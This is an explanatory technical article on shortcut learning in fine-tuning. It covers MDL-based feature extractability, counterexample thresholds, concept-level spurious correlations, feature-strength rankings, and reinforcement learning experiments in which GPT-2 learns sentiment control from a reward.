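| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 5 5 11 12 2 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Some two neighbours are equal | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 398 | 0.001 |

They trained a small recurrent network (an LSTM) from scratch on 200,000 sequences, half with both the target feature and the spurious feature and half with neither. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of these with sequences that had only the spurious feature. When the target feature was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once at least 0.1% of the sequences (200) were such counterexamples. When it was "the first and last numbers are equal", the network still made errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

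The results fit both hypotheses, but the test is coarse because it compares one very easy target feature with three very hard ones, and the ratio barely differs among those three. The MDL values for the hard features are also strangely high. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier takes only 200,000 bits, yet the hardest feature took about twice that. Lovering and colleagues found that the classifiers overfit the small early blocks and made confident wrong predictions, which take more than 1 bit per label to encode. For hard features, MDL therefore partly measures how badly a network overfits.

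### The test with grammar

In the main test, pre-trained models had to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In the training data, grammatical sentences also had a singular noun just before the verb, such as "lawyer" in this example. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a spurious-only sentence because it has the singular noun but the wrong verb form.

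Twenty such datasets covered three grammatical rules: subject–verb agreement, words like "ever" that need a negative context, and verbs whose object has moved to the front of a clause. The spurious features included sentence length, tense, and the presence of particular words. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, and p again ranged from 0% to 50%.

Target-only sentences are often hard to construct in natural language, so Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(target) by training the models to tell spurious-only sentences from sentences with both features. They checked this workaround on the number sequences, where it ranked the four target features in the same order as the direct method.

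For each dataset and model, they recorded the lowest p at which the model's F-score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, rose above 0.99. This *threshold rate* is the amount of evidence the model needs before it adopts the target feature. They then calculated the rank correlation between the threshold rate and relative extractability, which measures how similarly the two order the datasets. A strongly negative correlation means that the model needed less evidence when the target feature was easier to extract. Lovering's website also gives correlations between relative extractability and the average F-score over all values of p. These should be positive.

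| Model | Correlation with threshold rate | Correlation with average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

All four pre-trained models show the predicted pattern on both measures. The LSTM, which had only pre-trained word vectors, shows it on only one. It could learn just 11 of the 20 target features even in isolation, so for many datasets there was no real choice of feature to predict.

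These correlations are imprecise because each is computed from only 20 datasets. By a standard approximation, GPT-2's −0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.8. The datasets are also not fully independent, since they share three grammatical rules. The result doesn't depend on the exact definition of MDL. When Lovering and colleagues replaced it with the area under the validation loss curve, the correlations for the four pre-trained models ranged from −0.56 to −0.81.

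For RoBERTa and GPT-2, nearly all of the ratio's predictive power comes from how easy the shortcut is. In RoBERTa, MDL(spurious) alone has a correlation of −0.73 with the threshold rate, about as strong as the full ratio's, while MDL(target) alone has a correlation of only 0.14. The corresponding correlations for GPT-2 are −0.45 and −0.08. This may be because the target features came from only three rules and so varied less in difficulty. In T5, the target mattered more than the shortcut (0.48 against −0.27), but neither predicted the threshold rate nearly as well as the ratio did.

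In the datasets where the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models learned the target even at p = 0, when nothing in the training data favoured it. A perfect correlation in the data therefore doesn't always produce a shortcut. The reverse case is more worrying for anyone who relies on fine-tuning. A model may have the target feature, and be able to learn the task from it in isolation, but never use it because the spurious feature is easier to extract.

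### Does extractability cause the preference?

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes the model to use it. Features that are easy to extract may differ from hard ones in other ways, such as how many words of the sentence they affect, and one of those differences could be the cause. They suggest changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model to parse sentences, and then checking whether the model's preference for that feature changes too.

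Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this on a task where a model judges whether statements are true. It splits the activations into many separate features and compares those that a probe relies on with those that most affect the model's answer. Changing each group in turn suggests that many of the probe's features are readouts that don't drive the answer. Lovering and colleagues' version of MDL is less exposed to this problem because it involves training the whole model, but it still measures what a model can learn from one feature, not what it will do when two are available.

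Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closest to the missing experiment in *Learning Which Features Matter*, where they varied the amount of pre-training. They pre-trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while no negative sentence had either feature.

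Most of the models could learn most of the grammatical features in isolation, but they tended to use the surface feature when both features predicted the label. Models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical feature. Those pre-trained on 1 billion words switched when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples were counterexamples, and those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pre-trained on 1 million words never switched completely. RoBERTa-base often used the grammatical feature without any counterexamples, even when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly.

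So pre-training changes which feature a model prefers. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent a feature early and learn to prefer it only much later. Learning to prefer it could be a separate kind of learning, which the extractability account leaves out. But they judged whether a model represents a feature by its final accuracy, which MDL was meant to improve on. A model pre-trained on 100 million words could pass that test even if the feature is much harder to extract from it than from RoBERTa-base. Measuring MDL at each stage of pre-training would help to separate the two explanations, although more pre-training changes many things besides extractability.

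Lovering and colleagues' results imply that a model needs more counterexamples to stop using a shortcut that is easier to learn. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found the opposite in question answering, where easier shortcuts needed a smaller proportion of counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues required near-perfect performance, while the question-answering study looked for the point at which a model did equally well on examples that fit the shortcut and examples that broke it. A model can reach that point while still making many errors on both. This difference may explain the conflict, but the relation between how easy a shortcut is to learn and how many counterexamples are needed could also depend on the task.

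### Shortcuts based on whole concepts

Most of the spurious features discussed so far, such as the symbol 2 or the word "the", can be found with a simple text search. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies shortcuts based on what a text is about. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may label a complaint about a Thai steak as positive, even if it never saw the words "Thai steak" in training.

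They used ChatGPT to label the concepts in several review datasets, except for one set of restaurant reviews that already had human labels. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on both the original data and a version with a stronger correlation. In the restaurant reviews, for example, they removed every review that mentioned food without being positive. To measure reliance on a concept, they compared texts with and without it. With two labels, the measure is

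Bias = (accuracy gain from the concept on positive texts) − (accuracy gain from the concept on negative texts).

A model that ignores the concept should score about zero. For food in the restaurant reviews, the score rose from −0.7 to 14.9 percentage points. Accuracy on a balanced set of reviews that mention food fell from 74% to 58%. It also fell from 69% to 61% on reviews that don't mention food, so part of the drop probably has another cause, such as the smaller training set. The effect varied a lot between concepts. For food in Yelp reviews, the score rose only from 3.4 to 3.9, and for music in film reviews, it fell from 12.1 to 8.3.

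The 12.1 for music came from the original film reviews, a standard dataset that nobody had altered to create a shortcut. Ordinary accuracy would barely have revealed the shortcut. The model was only about 3 points less accurate on reviews that mention music than on the others, because the shortcut helps on positive reviews and hurts on negative ones, and the two effects largely cancel.

Zhou and colleagues also masked the ten words most strongly associated with each concept in the training data. This reduced the bias in most cases but didn't remove it, and for colour in shoe reviews the bias rose from 1.4 to 5.9, so the model must be relying on more than a few words. In DistilBERT's internal representations, they found that words for the same concept, such as "teal" and "maroon", clustered together.

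These results fit the extractability account, although the study didn't measure MDL. "Mentions food" would be a complicated rule to write in terms of letters or words, but it is probably easy to learn for a model that already represents food words similarly. Searching a dataset for suspicious words will therefore miss some shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did, and the model learned to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentioned it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found an even more abstract shortcut, in which language models associate particular sequences of parts of speech with particular subject areas. This association can sometimes override the meaning of a prompt.

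### Ranking features by strength

If some features are generally easier for a model than others, one should be able to rank them. Researchers tried this in a larger set of experiments with 37 features of short passages, including the language, the tone, and whether the passage contained a false claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two features at once. In one case, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted these by language. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) hypothesises that a text's language dominates a model's representations when the language is both informative about the label and easy to recognise, which fits this result.

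With 663 workable pairs of features, the researchers could treat the results as a tournament. They gave each feature A a single number, its *feature strength* S(A), so that

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B),

where D(A, B) is how strongly the model follows A over B on the two held-out combinations, measured in log-odds. A difference of 5 corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. When they left one pair out and predicted it from the others, they named the right winner 92% of the time. Whenever A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98% of cases. Language and leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is bad news for anyone who wants to train a classifier to detect them.

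An AI system carried out most of this work under human direction. The researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but they were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

The ranking supports the central idea of Lovering and colleagues, that some features are easier than others and that this predicts which one a model will use. It was also fairly consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 between Qwen3-1.7B and four others. But each feature's strength is estimated from the contests, so one can predict the result for a new pair only if both features have already competed against others. Predicting the result from MDL is more ambitious because MDL is measured for each feature separately.

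The same researchers also trained simple linear probes on the model's activations, averaged over each passage, without changing the model. The probes often relied on different features than the fine-tuned models did, and the two rankings of features had a correlation of only 0.63. A feature's strength in the probes depended mostly on how much it changed the average activations. Fine-tuning gave much more weight to small planted cues, such as a single odd string of characters. This is a reason to measure extractability by training the whole model, as Lovering and colleagues did.

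Naming the intended feature in the prompt also affected fine-tuning and probing differently. When the prompt said to distinguish code from prose, the fine-tuned model learned that distinction instead of the language. Across all the pairs, naming a feature usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more, though some of the strongest features were used less when named. The probes and the activations for the passage hardly changed, even though the model had read the same instruction before the passage. So the instruction changed which feature the model learned in fine-tuning without making that feature much more prominent in its representation of the text. Extractability alone doesn't explain this. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the models had no description of the task, so there was less besides extractability to influence which feature they learned.

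Another result doesn't fit any account that predicts the learned feature from a single number for each feature. When the researchers trained the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned to use mood. When they trained it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned to use confidence, although only the pairing of the features had changed. Most pairs of features didn't behave like this, and the researchers couldn't find out what distinguished the exceptions. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) suggests a measure that might do better. It extends the dataset according to each rule and compares how many bits a learner needs to encode each extended dataset as a whole, so the result can depend on how the features combine.

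The result was also unpredictable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of those training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

The last complication is that Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues state the evidence hypothesis in terms of p, the proportion of counterexamples, but in the feature-strength experiments the *number* of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues couldn't have noticed this, because they kept the size of each training set fixed. Their p = 0.001 meant 200 counterexamples in the number task but only 2 in the grammar task. The compression account predicts that the switch requires neither a fixed number nor a fixed proportion. In its worked example, the switch to the rating rule took about 190 counterexamples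 at p = 0.05 and 127 at p = 0.01, so a fivefold difference in the proportion changed the number needed by a factor of only 1.5.

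## What happened when GPT-2 learned sentiment control from a reward?

In the experiments described so far, the model was given the right answer for every training input. Cruz and colleagues wanted to know whether extractability and counterexamples still predict which feature a model will use when it gets only a score for the text it writes. The film task with the word "review" is one of six versions of their main experiment. They presented the study at a workshop of NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference.

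### How the training works

Most of the setup matches *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a public tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tutorial uses PPO to make GPT-2 continue film reviews with praise. A related model on Hugging Face learned to write praise, complaints or neutral text depending on a marker at the start of the prompt. It continued "I watched this movie when" with "I was younger it was wonderful" when the marker was "positive" and "it was released and was awful" when it was "negative". Training it took 51,200 samples, the same number that Cruz and colleagues used.

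GPT-2 can therefore learn from a reward to follow a single explicit cue. Cruz and colleagues replaced the marker with a prefix containing two cues that nearly always agree in training. A training run has five steps.

1. The starting model is a GPT-2 that has already trained for one pass on IMDb reviews, a standard set of 50,000 film reviews with positive or negative labels. The original GPT-2 tends to write positive text, and the extra training makes the starting point more neutral.
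2. There are 24,576 training prompts, each 16 tokens long. A prompt is the beginning of a real review with a planted prefix, such as "8/10 review:".
3. The model writes a continuation of 48 tokens.
4. The sentiment classifier M scores the prompt and the continuation together.
5. PPO updates the model after every 256 prompts. After 200 such rounds, the model has seen each prompt about twice.

The training also includes a KL penalty, with β starting at 0.2.

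M is a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on the same film reviews. According to Hugging Face's *distilbert-imdb*, it labels 92.8% of its evaluation reviews correctly. It serves as the reward model, although it was trained on human sentiment labels rather than human comparisons between responses.

The starting model had also been trained on the reviews that the prompts come from, because the training script in Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB* joins the whole dataset into one file and holds nothing out. This shouldn't affect which planted cue the model follows, since the prefixes weren't in that file. But the policy, the prompts and the reward model all come from one narrow kind of text, so this is an easier setting for RL than most.

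### What the reward measures

The reward is M(x + y) or −M(x + y), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If M is a probability, the simplest rescaling gives M(x + y) if the prompt has the target feature and 1 − M(x + y) if it doesn't. In the Hugging Face tutorial, the raw scores for "this movie was really good!!" convert to a 99% probability of being positive, and those for "this movie was really bad!!" convert to 0.6%. After a high rating, praise this clear would get a reward of about 0.99, and an equally clear complaint would get about 0.01. After a low rating, the rewards would be reversed.

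A prompt has no single correct continuation for the target feature to predict, so Cruz and colleagues adapted the definition that Lovering and colleagues used for classification. The adapted version has two reward functions, one for praise and one for complaints, and the target feature determines which one applies to a prompt. The model has to infer from the prompt which one that is.

Because M also reads the prompt, the model doesn't fully control its reward. If a prompt has a high rating followed by "I hated every minute", even an enthusiastic continuation has to outweigh those words. The rating may also matter, since a classifier trained on film reviews could well treat "3/10" as negative. That would raise the reward on low-rated prompts whatever the model writes.

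The fixed bonus probably does little harm to learning, since PPO compares each reward with the reward predicted for that prompt, which mostly cancels the bonus out. But it makes reward levels hard to compare across tasks, because some other tasks use prefixes, such as a hyphen or a dollar sign, that contain no opinion about the film. Changes in reward within one task are easier to interpret.

### The six pairs of features

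Cruz and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of relative extractability. They measured MDL (the number of bits a classifier needs to learn a feature) on the IMDb-trained GPT-2 and averaged over five runs. As before, a relative extractability below 1 means the target feature is harder to detect than the spurious one.

| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(spurious) | MDL(target) | Relative extractability |
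|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| `score` | High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| `film_vs_movie` | "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| `#_second` | Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| `$_first` | Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
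| `-_start` | Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

Cruz and colleagues designed the number of spaces as an extreme case, a feature that is practically impossible to extract. A model has to count the spaces exactly to tell whether the number is even, and no single token hints at the answer. This is a longer version of the XOR rule from LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

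The tasks `whitespace_count` and `-_start` use the same two features, a hyphen and spaces, with the target and spurious roles swapped. The hyphen took 171 bits as a spurious feature and 159 as a target, and the spaces took 907 and 897, so the measurements are at least consistent. But the six tasks are less varied than they look, because these two share their features and two others differ mainly in the order of a dollar sign and a hash sign.

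### How much reward does a shortcut lose?

In the `score` task at p = 0.05, about 1,229 of the 24,576 training prompts are spurious-only, like "3/10 review: ...". If the right tone always earned 1 and the wrong tone 0, a model that perfectly followed the word "review" would fail only on these 5% of prompts and earn an average reward of 0.95. Switching to the rating would raise that average by only 0.05.

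The same assumption gives the reward of other simple policies. The values in this table are idealised and don't come from the paper.

| Policy | Both | Neither | Spurious-only | Target-only | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise if the target is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praise if the spurious feature is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Praise only if both are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
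| Always complain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 + p)/2 |

A training run that ends with an average reward of 0.95 looks successful, since some shortfall is normal when some prompts begin with an opinion that the continuation can't fully outweigh. At p = 0.01, there are about 246 spurious-only prompts, and following the shortcut gives an average reward of 0.99, so the average shows almost no sign of the shortcut.

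High reward on spurious-only prompts isn't enough either, since the last two policies in the table also get it. Telling these policies apart requires results for all four groups, which Cruz and colleagues report.

### Results without counterexamples

The two rules disagree on spurious-only and target-only prompts. At p = 0, the average reward on these prompts rose with relative extractability, as the extractability hypothesis predicts.

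The two tasks with swapped roles illustrate this most clearly. In `-_start`, the hyphen is the target feature, and the model earned high reward on target-only prompts even at p = 0. In `whitespace_count`, the hyphen is the spurious feature, and the model didn't earn high reward on spurious-only prompts until half the training data contradicted the hyphen. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 followed the hyphen in both tasks, whether or not the reward depended on it. Both tasks use the same two features, so the difference can't be due to some other property of the hyphen or the spaces. However, nearly any theory of learning would predict that a model prefers a visible symbol to an exact count, so the result is little help in predicting what a model learns when the two features are more evenly matched.

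The average reward over the two test groups also doesn't always show which rule the model learned. In the idealised table, the average is 1 for a model that follows the target and 0 for one that follows the spurious feature, but it is 0.5 both for a model that always complains and for one that writes praise only when both features are present. An intermediate average could therefore mean that the model partly uses each feature or that it uses a different rule.

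### Results with counterexamples

In line with the evidence hypothesis, reward on spurious-only prompts generally rose with p, but the amount of evidence needed depended on the task. When the target feature was very easy to extract, this reward was high at every p. It became high at p = 0.01 (about 246 prompts) in `film_vs_movie`, p = 0.05 (about 1,229) in `score` and p = 0.5 (about 12,288) in `whitespace_count`.

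This order fits the two hypotheses, but the support is weaker than it seems. `film_vs_movie` and `score` have nearly the same relative extractability (0.65 and 0.57, each ±0.05), so their order is uncertain. Cruz and colleagues also tried only a few values of p, so the real thresholds could be much lower than reported. The threshold for `whitespace_count` probably doesn't show that the model learned the target feature.

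Raising p also makes complaints the right response more often, because every spurious-only prompt calls for one. Complaints are the right response to 50% of the training prompts at p = 0, 60% at p = 0.2 and 75% at p = 0.5. A model that drifts towards complaining will therefore do better on spurious-only prompts without having learned anything about the target. This can't explain the change in `film_vs_movie`, which came at p = 0.01, when complaints were the right response to only 50.5% of the prompts.

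A drift towards complaints can't explain `score` either, because it would have lowered the reward on target-only prompts such as "9/10: ...", and that reward rose with p. The model never saw a target-only prompt in training, so it must have learned something about the rating from the spurious-only prompts that carried over. Of the six tasks, `score` gives the best evidence that counterexamples can lead a model to use the target feature.

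### Why were the target-only results mixed?

Except in `score` and `-_start`, the models mostly didn't learn to handle target-only prompts well, even with many spurious-only prompts in training. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat the three training groups as separate cases. For example, a model could learn to write praise after "A film review:" and complaints after both "A movie review:" and "Movie review:". This would earn full reward in training without teaching the model what to write after "Film review:".

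They think `score` may have been easier because its features are tied to particular tokens in fixed positions. The rating always comes first, and the word "review", if present, comes right after it. But in `#_second`, the dollar sign comes after the hash sign in training and at the very start of a target-only prompt. `film_vs_movie` has a similar problem. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "Film" at the start of a text and "film" in the middle of a sentence, and only the latter appears in the training prefixes. These models may have failed because the prompt differed from the training prefixes rather than because they relied on the spurious feature. The same problem affected HANS.

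The meaning of the rating may also have helped. A model that has read thousands of film reviews probably already tends to write praise after "9/10", but nothing in its earlier training connects a dollar sign with praise. MDL measures how easily a model can detect a feature, not whether it already associates that feature with the right behaviour. This earlier association can't be the whole explanation, since the reward on target-only prompts still depended on p.

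### The collapse on prompts with both features

In `whitespace_count`, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when p was high, even though these prompts were in the training data and the right response was praise. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to behave as if the target feature was never there, and so always wrote negative text.

The idealised rewards show why this would happen. Always complaining is right on the prompts with neither feature, which make up (1 − p)/2 of the data, and on the spurious-only prompts, which make up p. The average reward is

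(1 − p)/2 + p = (1 + p)/2,

or 0.75 at p = 0.5. Following the hyphen earns 1 − p, which is only 0.5 at that point. Always complaining becomes the better policy once (1 + p)/2 is greater than 1 − p, which happens at p = 1/3.

| p | Follow the hyphen | Always complain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If a model can detect the hyphen but not whether the number of spaces is even, no policy does better than the higher number in each row. So the model should follow the hyphen at p = 0.2 and always complain at p = 0.5. Reward would then become high on spurious-only prompts and collapse on prompts with both features, as reported. In that case, the extra counterexamples would have removed the shortcut without teaching the model the target feature.

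Cruz and colleagues call the policy suboptimal and suggest that RL fine-tuning is less likely than supervised fine-tuning to find the best one. In their grammar experiments, Lovering and colleagues found that errors on prompts with both features were generally low and stable. But their target features were also much easier to learn. BERT and T5 could learn each one in isolation with over 99% accuracy, while the number of spaces was designed to be nearly impossible to learn. At p = 0.5, a supervised classifier that couldn't detect the target would also do best by always giving the negative label, so the `whitespace_count` result alone doesn't show that the reward caused the suboptimal policy.

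### The same test with digits

Cruz and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with sequences of digits, based on Lovering and colleagues' number task. A small transformer with 15 million parameters gets a prompt of ten digits and writes five more. It should write an increasing sequence if the target feature is present and a decreasing one otherwise.

The reward is the number of neighbouring pairs that go in the right direction, divided by four. For example, 1 3 4 7 9 earns 1 if the target feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and 2 5 4 7 9 earns 0.75 or 0.25. The reward doesn't use a classifier or count the prompt, which avoids two complications of the film tasks.

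The spurious feature is always the presence of a 2. All the prompts in the table contain one.

| Target feature | Prompt | MDL(spurious) | MDL(target) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains a 1 | 0792551434 | 214 | 213 | 1.01 |
| The first two digits are equal | 7753121908 | 213 | 404 | 0.53 |
| Some two neighbours are equal | 3499215785 | 215 | 514 | 0.42 |
| The first and last digits are equal | 6916736256 | 215 | 741 | 0.29 |

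When the target was "contains a 1", the model earned a reward of more than 0.9 at a spurious-only rate of 0.1. When the target was "the first and last digits are equal", it didn't earn high reward on either spurious-only or target-only prompts at that rate, and it needed much more evidence to get close to the maximum.

This is a better test of extractability than the original number task, because the ratios of the three hard features range from 0.29 to 0.53 instead of being almost the same. The spurious feature is the same throughout and takes about the same number of bits, so the differences must come from the target. The result supports the link between ease of learning and feature choice in RL. However, the network works only with digits and has no language pre-training, so the experiment doesn't test whether such pre-training determines which features are easy.

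Cruz and colleagues found that reward varied more than in the supervised version on prompts with both features or neither, and that models with hard targets did worse on target-only prompts. The collapse also happened again, with a sharp drop on prompts with both features when the target was hard and p was high. This time it is harder to explain the collapse by saying that the feature was impossible to learn, because the LSTMs that Lovering and colleagues trained on the same four target features all eventually learned to recognise the target when the spurious feature was present. But the two experiments also used different networks, and Lovering and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers instead of ten digits, so the training method may not be the only cause.

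### Toxicity and a larger GPT-2

In another version, the same small GPT-2 learned to control the toxicity of its text. Cruz and colleagues used 19,968 prompts of 8 tokens each and had the model add 24 more tokens to each prompt. They used four pairs of features.

| Task | MDL(spurious) | MDL(target) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | 245 | 829 | 0.29 |
| `score` | 96 | 216 | 0.45 |
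| `whitespace_start` | 282 | 137 | 2.06 |
| `-_start` | 851 | 249 | 3.42 |

In `score`, the word "prompt" replaces "review" as the spurious feature. In `whitespace_start`, the target feature is a space at the start and the spurious feature is a full stop. As in the film tasks, reward on spurious-only and target-only prompts at p = 0 rose with relative extractability. This suggests the pattern isn't specific to film reviews, but the paper doesn't describe the classifier behind the toxicity reward, which makes the result harder to interpret.

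The table also shows that a feature's extractability depends on the text around it. The hyphen and the spaces in `-_start` have a ratio of 5.64 with film reviews but only 3.42 here, so one measurement of a feature doesn't apply to every dataset.

Cruz and colleagues repeated three of the film tasks with GPT-2-large, which has about six times as many parameters. Reward at p = 0 again rose with relative extractability. But they didn't have the hardware to measure MDL for the larger model, so they used the values from the small one. This hardly matters for the hyphen and the spaces, because the gap is so large. It could matter for `film_vs_movie`, which has a ratio of 0.65. If the larger model can tell "film" from "movie" more easily, the ratio could be closer to 1 or even above it. The experiment shows that the small model's measurements roughly predict the larger model's behaviour, but it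 doesn't show how extractability changes with size.

### Few tasks and missing runs

Cruz and colleagues describe their correlations as statistically significant and as strong evidence for both hypotheses. They plot the results with a fitted curve and a 95% confidence band, but don't give correlation coefficients. The number of feature pairs limits how much the results can show. If extractability had no effect, six tasks would fall in the predicted order by chance once in 720 times, four tasks once in 24, and three tasks once in 6. Even a perfect ordering for GPT-2-large would therefore be weak evidence on its own. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't help much, because they would use the same features.

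More pairs could be tested without much compute. The similar Hugging Face tutorial needed about two hours on one GPU for 20,000 samples, though with shorter texts, and Cruz and colleagues have published their code. Pairs with ratios between about 0.7 and 1.3 would be especially useful, because the film tasks have none in that range, where one would expect the model to switch from the spurious feature to the target.

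Another problem is that Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model didn't earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They took this as a sign that training had failed, and argued that developers would normally keep only a model that improves on the original. This is reasonable, but the filter treats two kinds of failure differently. It would exclude a model that always writes praise, because that model earns nothing on these prompts, but keep one that always complains, because it earns full reward on them.

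This could bias the results for the separate groups. A model that always complains scores 1 on spurious-only prompts and 0 on target-only prompts, and a model that always praises does the reverse. Removing only the models that always praise raises the average on spurious-only prompts and lowers it on target-only prompts, and Cruz and colleagues report a gap in that direction. The average over both groups at p = 0 is less of a concern because both policies score 0.5. The paper doesn't report how many runs the filter removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

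The paper also describes the tasks inconsistently. In the figure that introduces `score`, a rating is high if it is above 6/10, while in the table of prefixes high ratings are drawn from 6 to 10. That difference matters little, but the same table gives the range of low ratings as 1 to 10, which overlaps with the high ones. If that were right, the model would often have been rewarded for complaining after "9/10: ...", although the target-only test rewards praise after the same kind of prompt. Reward on target-only prompts could then hardly have risen with p, as it did, so the 10 is probably a misprint for 5.

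The toxicity version has a similar problem. Its space count is supposed to cover the first 11 tokens, but its prompts are only 8 tokens long. Either the count covered fewer tokens or the prompts left out some of the text that determined the reward.

Cruz and colleagues point out that they used only one target feature and one spurious feature at a time. Real prompts contain many possible cues, several of which may partly predict the reward, and a model could combine them. A ratio measured for a single pair of features doesn't show what happens in that case. They also warn against applying the extractability hypothesis to the most capable models without further tests.

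GPT-2 was already small and old in 2023, and Warstadt and colleagues' results suggest that more pre-training can change which features a model prefers. But newer systems still learn shortcuts of this kind. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with RL can learn to call a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, even when the task doesn't require the tool.

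## Does learning from a reward rely on shortcuts more than learning from examples?

The film experiment shows that extractability and counterexamples also matter in RL, but it doesn't show whether RL is more prone to shortcuts than supervised fine-tuning. No published study appears to have compared the two methods directly on a cue planted in the prompt. The existing evidence suggests that RL is slow to correct a shortcut once the model rarely gives the right response, while supervised fine-tuning copies irrelevant patterns from the example responses.

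### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the training method and keeps the starting model, the prompts, the pair of features and the number of counterexamples the same. For the film task, researchers could have the starting model write several continuations of each prompt and keep one with the right tone. They could then fine-tune one copy of the model on these examples and train another copy using the sentiment score as the reward.

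Cruz and colleagues had no supervised version of this kind, so they compared their digit experiment with Lovering and colleagues' published results. Reward was more variable in RL and target-only performance was weaker, but the tasks also differed. The supervised network only had to sort sequences into two classes, while the RL model had to write them. A model that has learned to write increasing sequences can still put one digit out of order and lose a quarter of the reward, so some of the extra variation may be unrelated to which feature the model used.

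Unequal data can also make one method look better than the other. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reported that RL models adapt when the rules of a task change and supervised models don't. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, re-examined this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. A Qwen model fine-tuned on bare answers solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the prompt gave new names but the puzzle still accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93%, because it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

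An RL model solved between 55% and 76% of the renamed puzzles, depending on the new names. This model had first been briefly fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on such reasoning without RL gave scores between 22% and 80%. When Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves in training, the model fine-tuned on bare answers scored between 84% and 92%. The RL model never trained on varied names, so this doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is better. But changing the data made more difference here than changing the method.

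*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it used the same training data and schedule for both methods. On a test of misleading visual cues, a vision-language model's accuracy fell by nearly the same amount after supervised fine-tuning (2.66 points) and after RL (2.90 points). But the baselines differed, since the RL result was compared with a model that reasoned step by step. The test also uses naturally occurring cues rather than cues of a chosen strength, so it can't show how either method responds to more counterexamples.

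### When the right response is rare

In RL, a model learns only from responses it gives. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response, and the policy gives the right one with probability q. Training changes q through a *logit*, here the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)). Supervised fine-tuning maximises log q, whose gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − q. RL with a reward of 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one maximises the expected reward, which is q, and its gradient is q(1 − q).

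| q | Supervised gradient, 1 − q | Expected RL gradient, q(1 − q) | Chance of a right response in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

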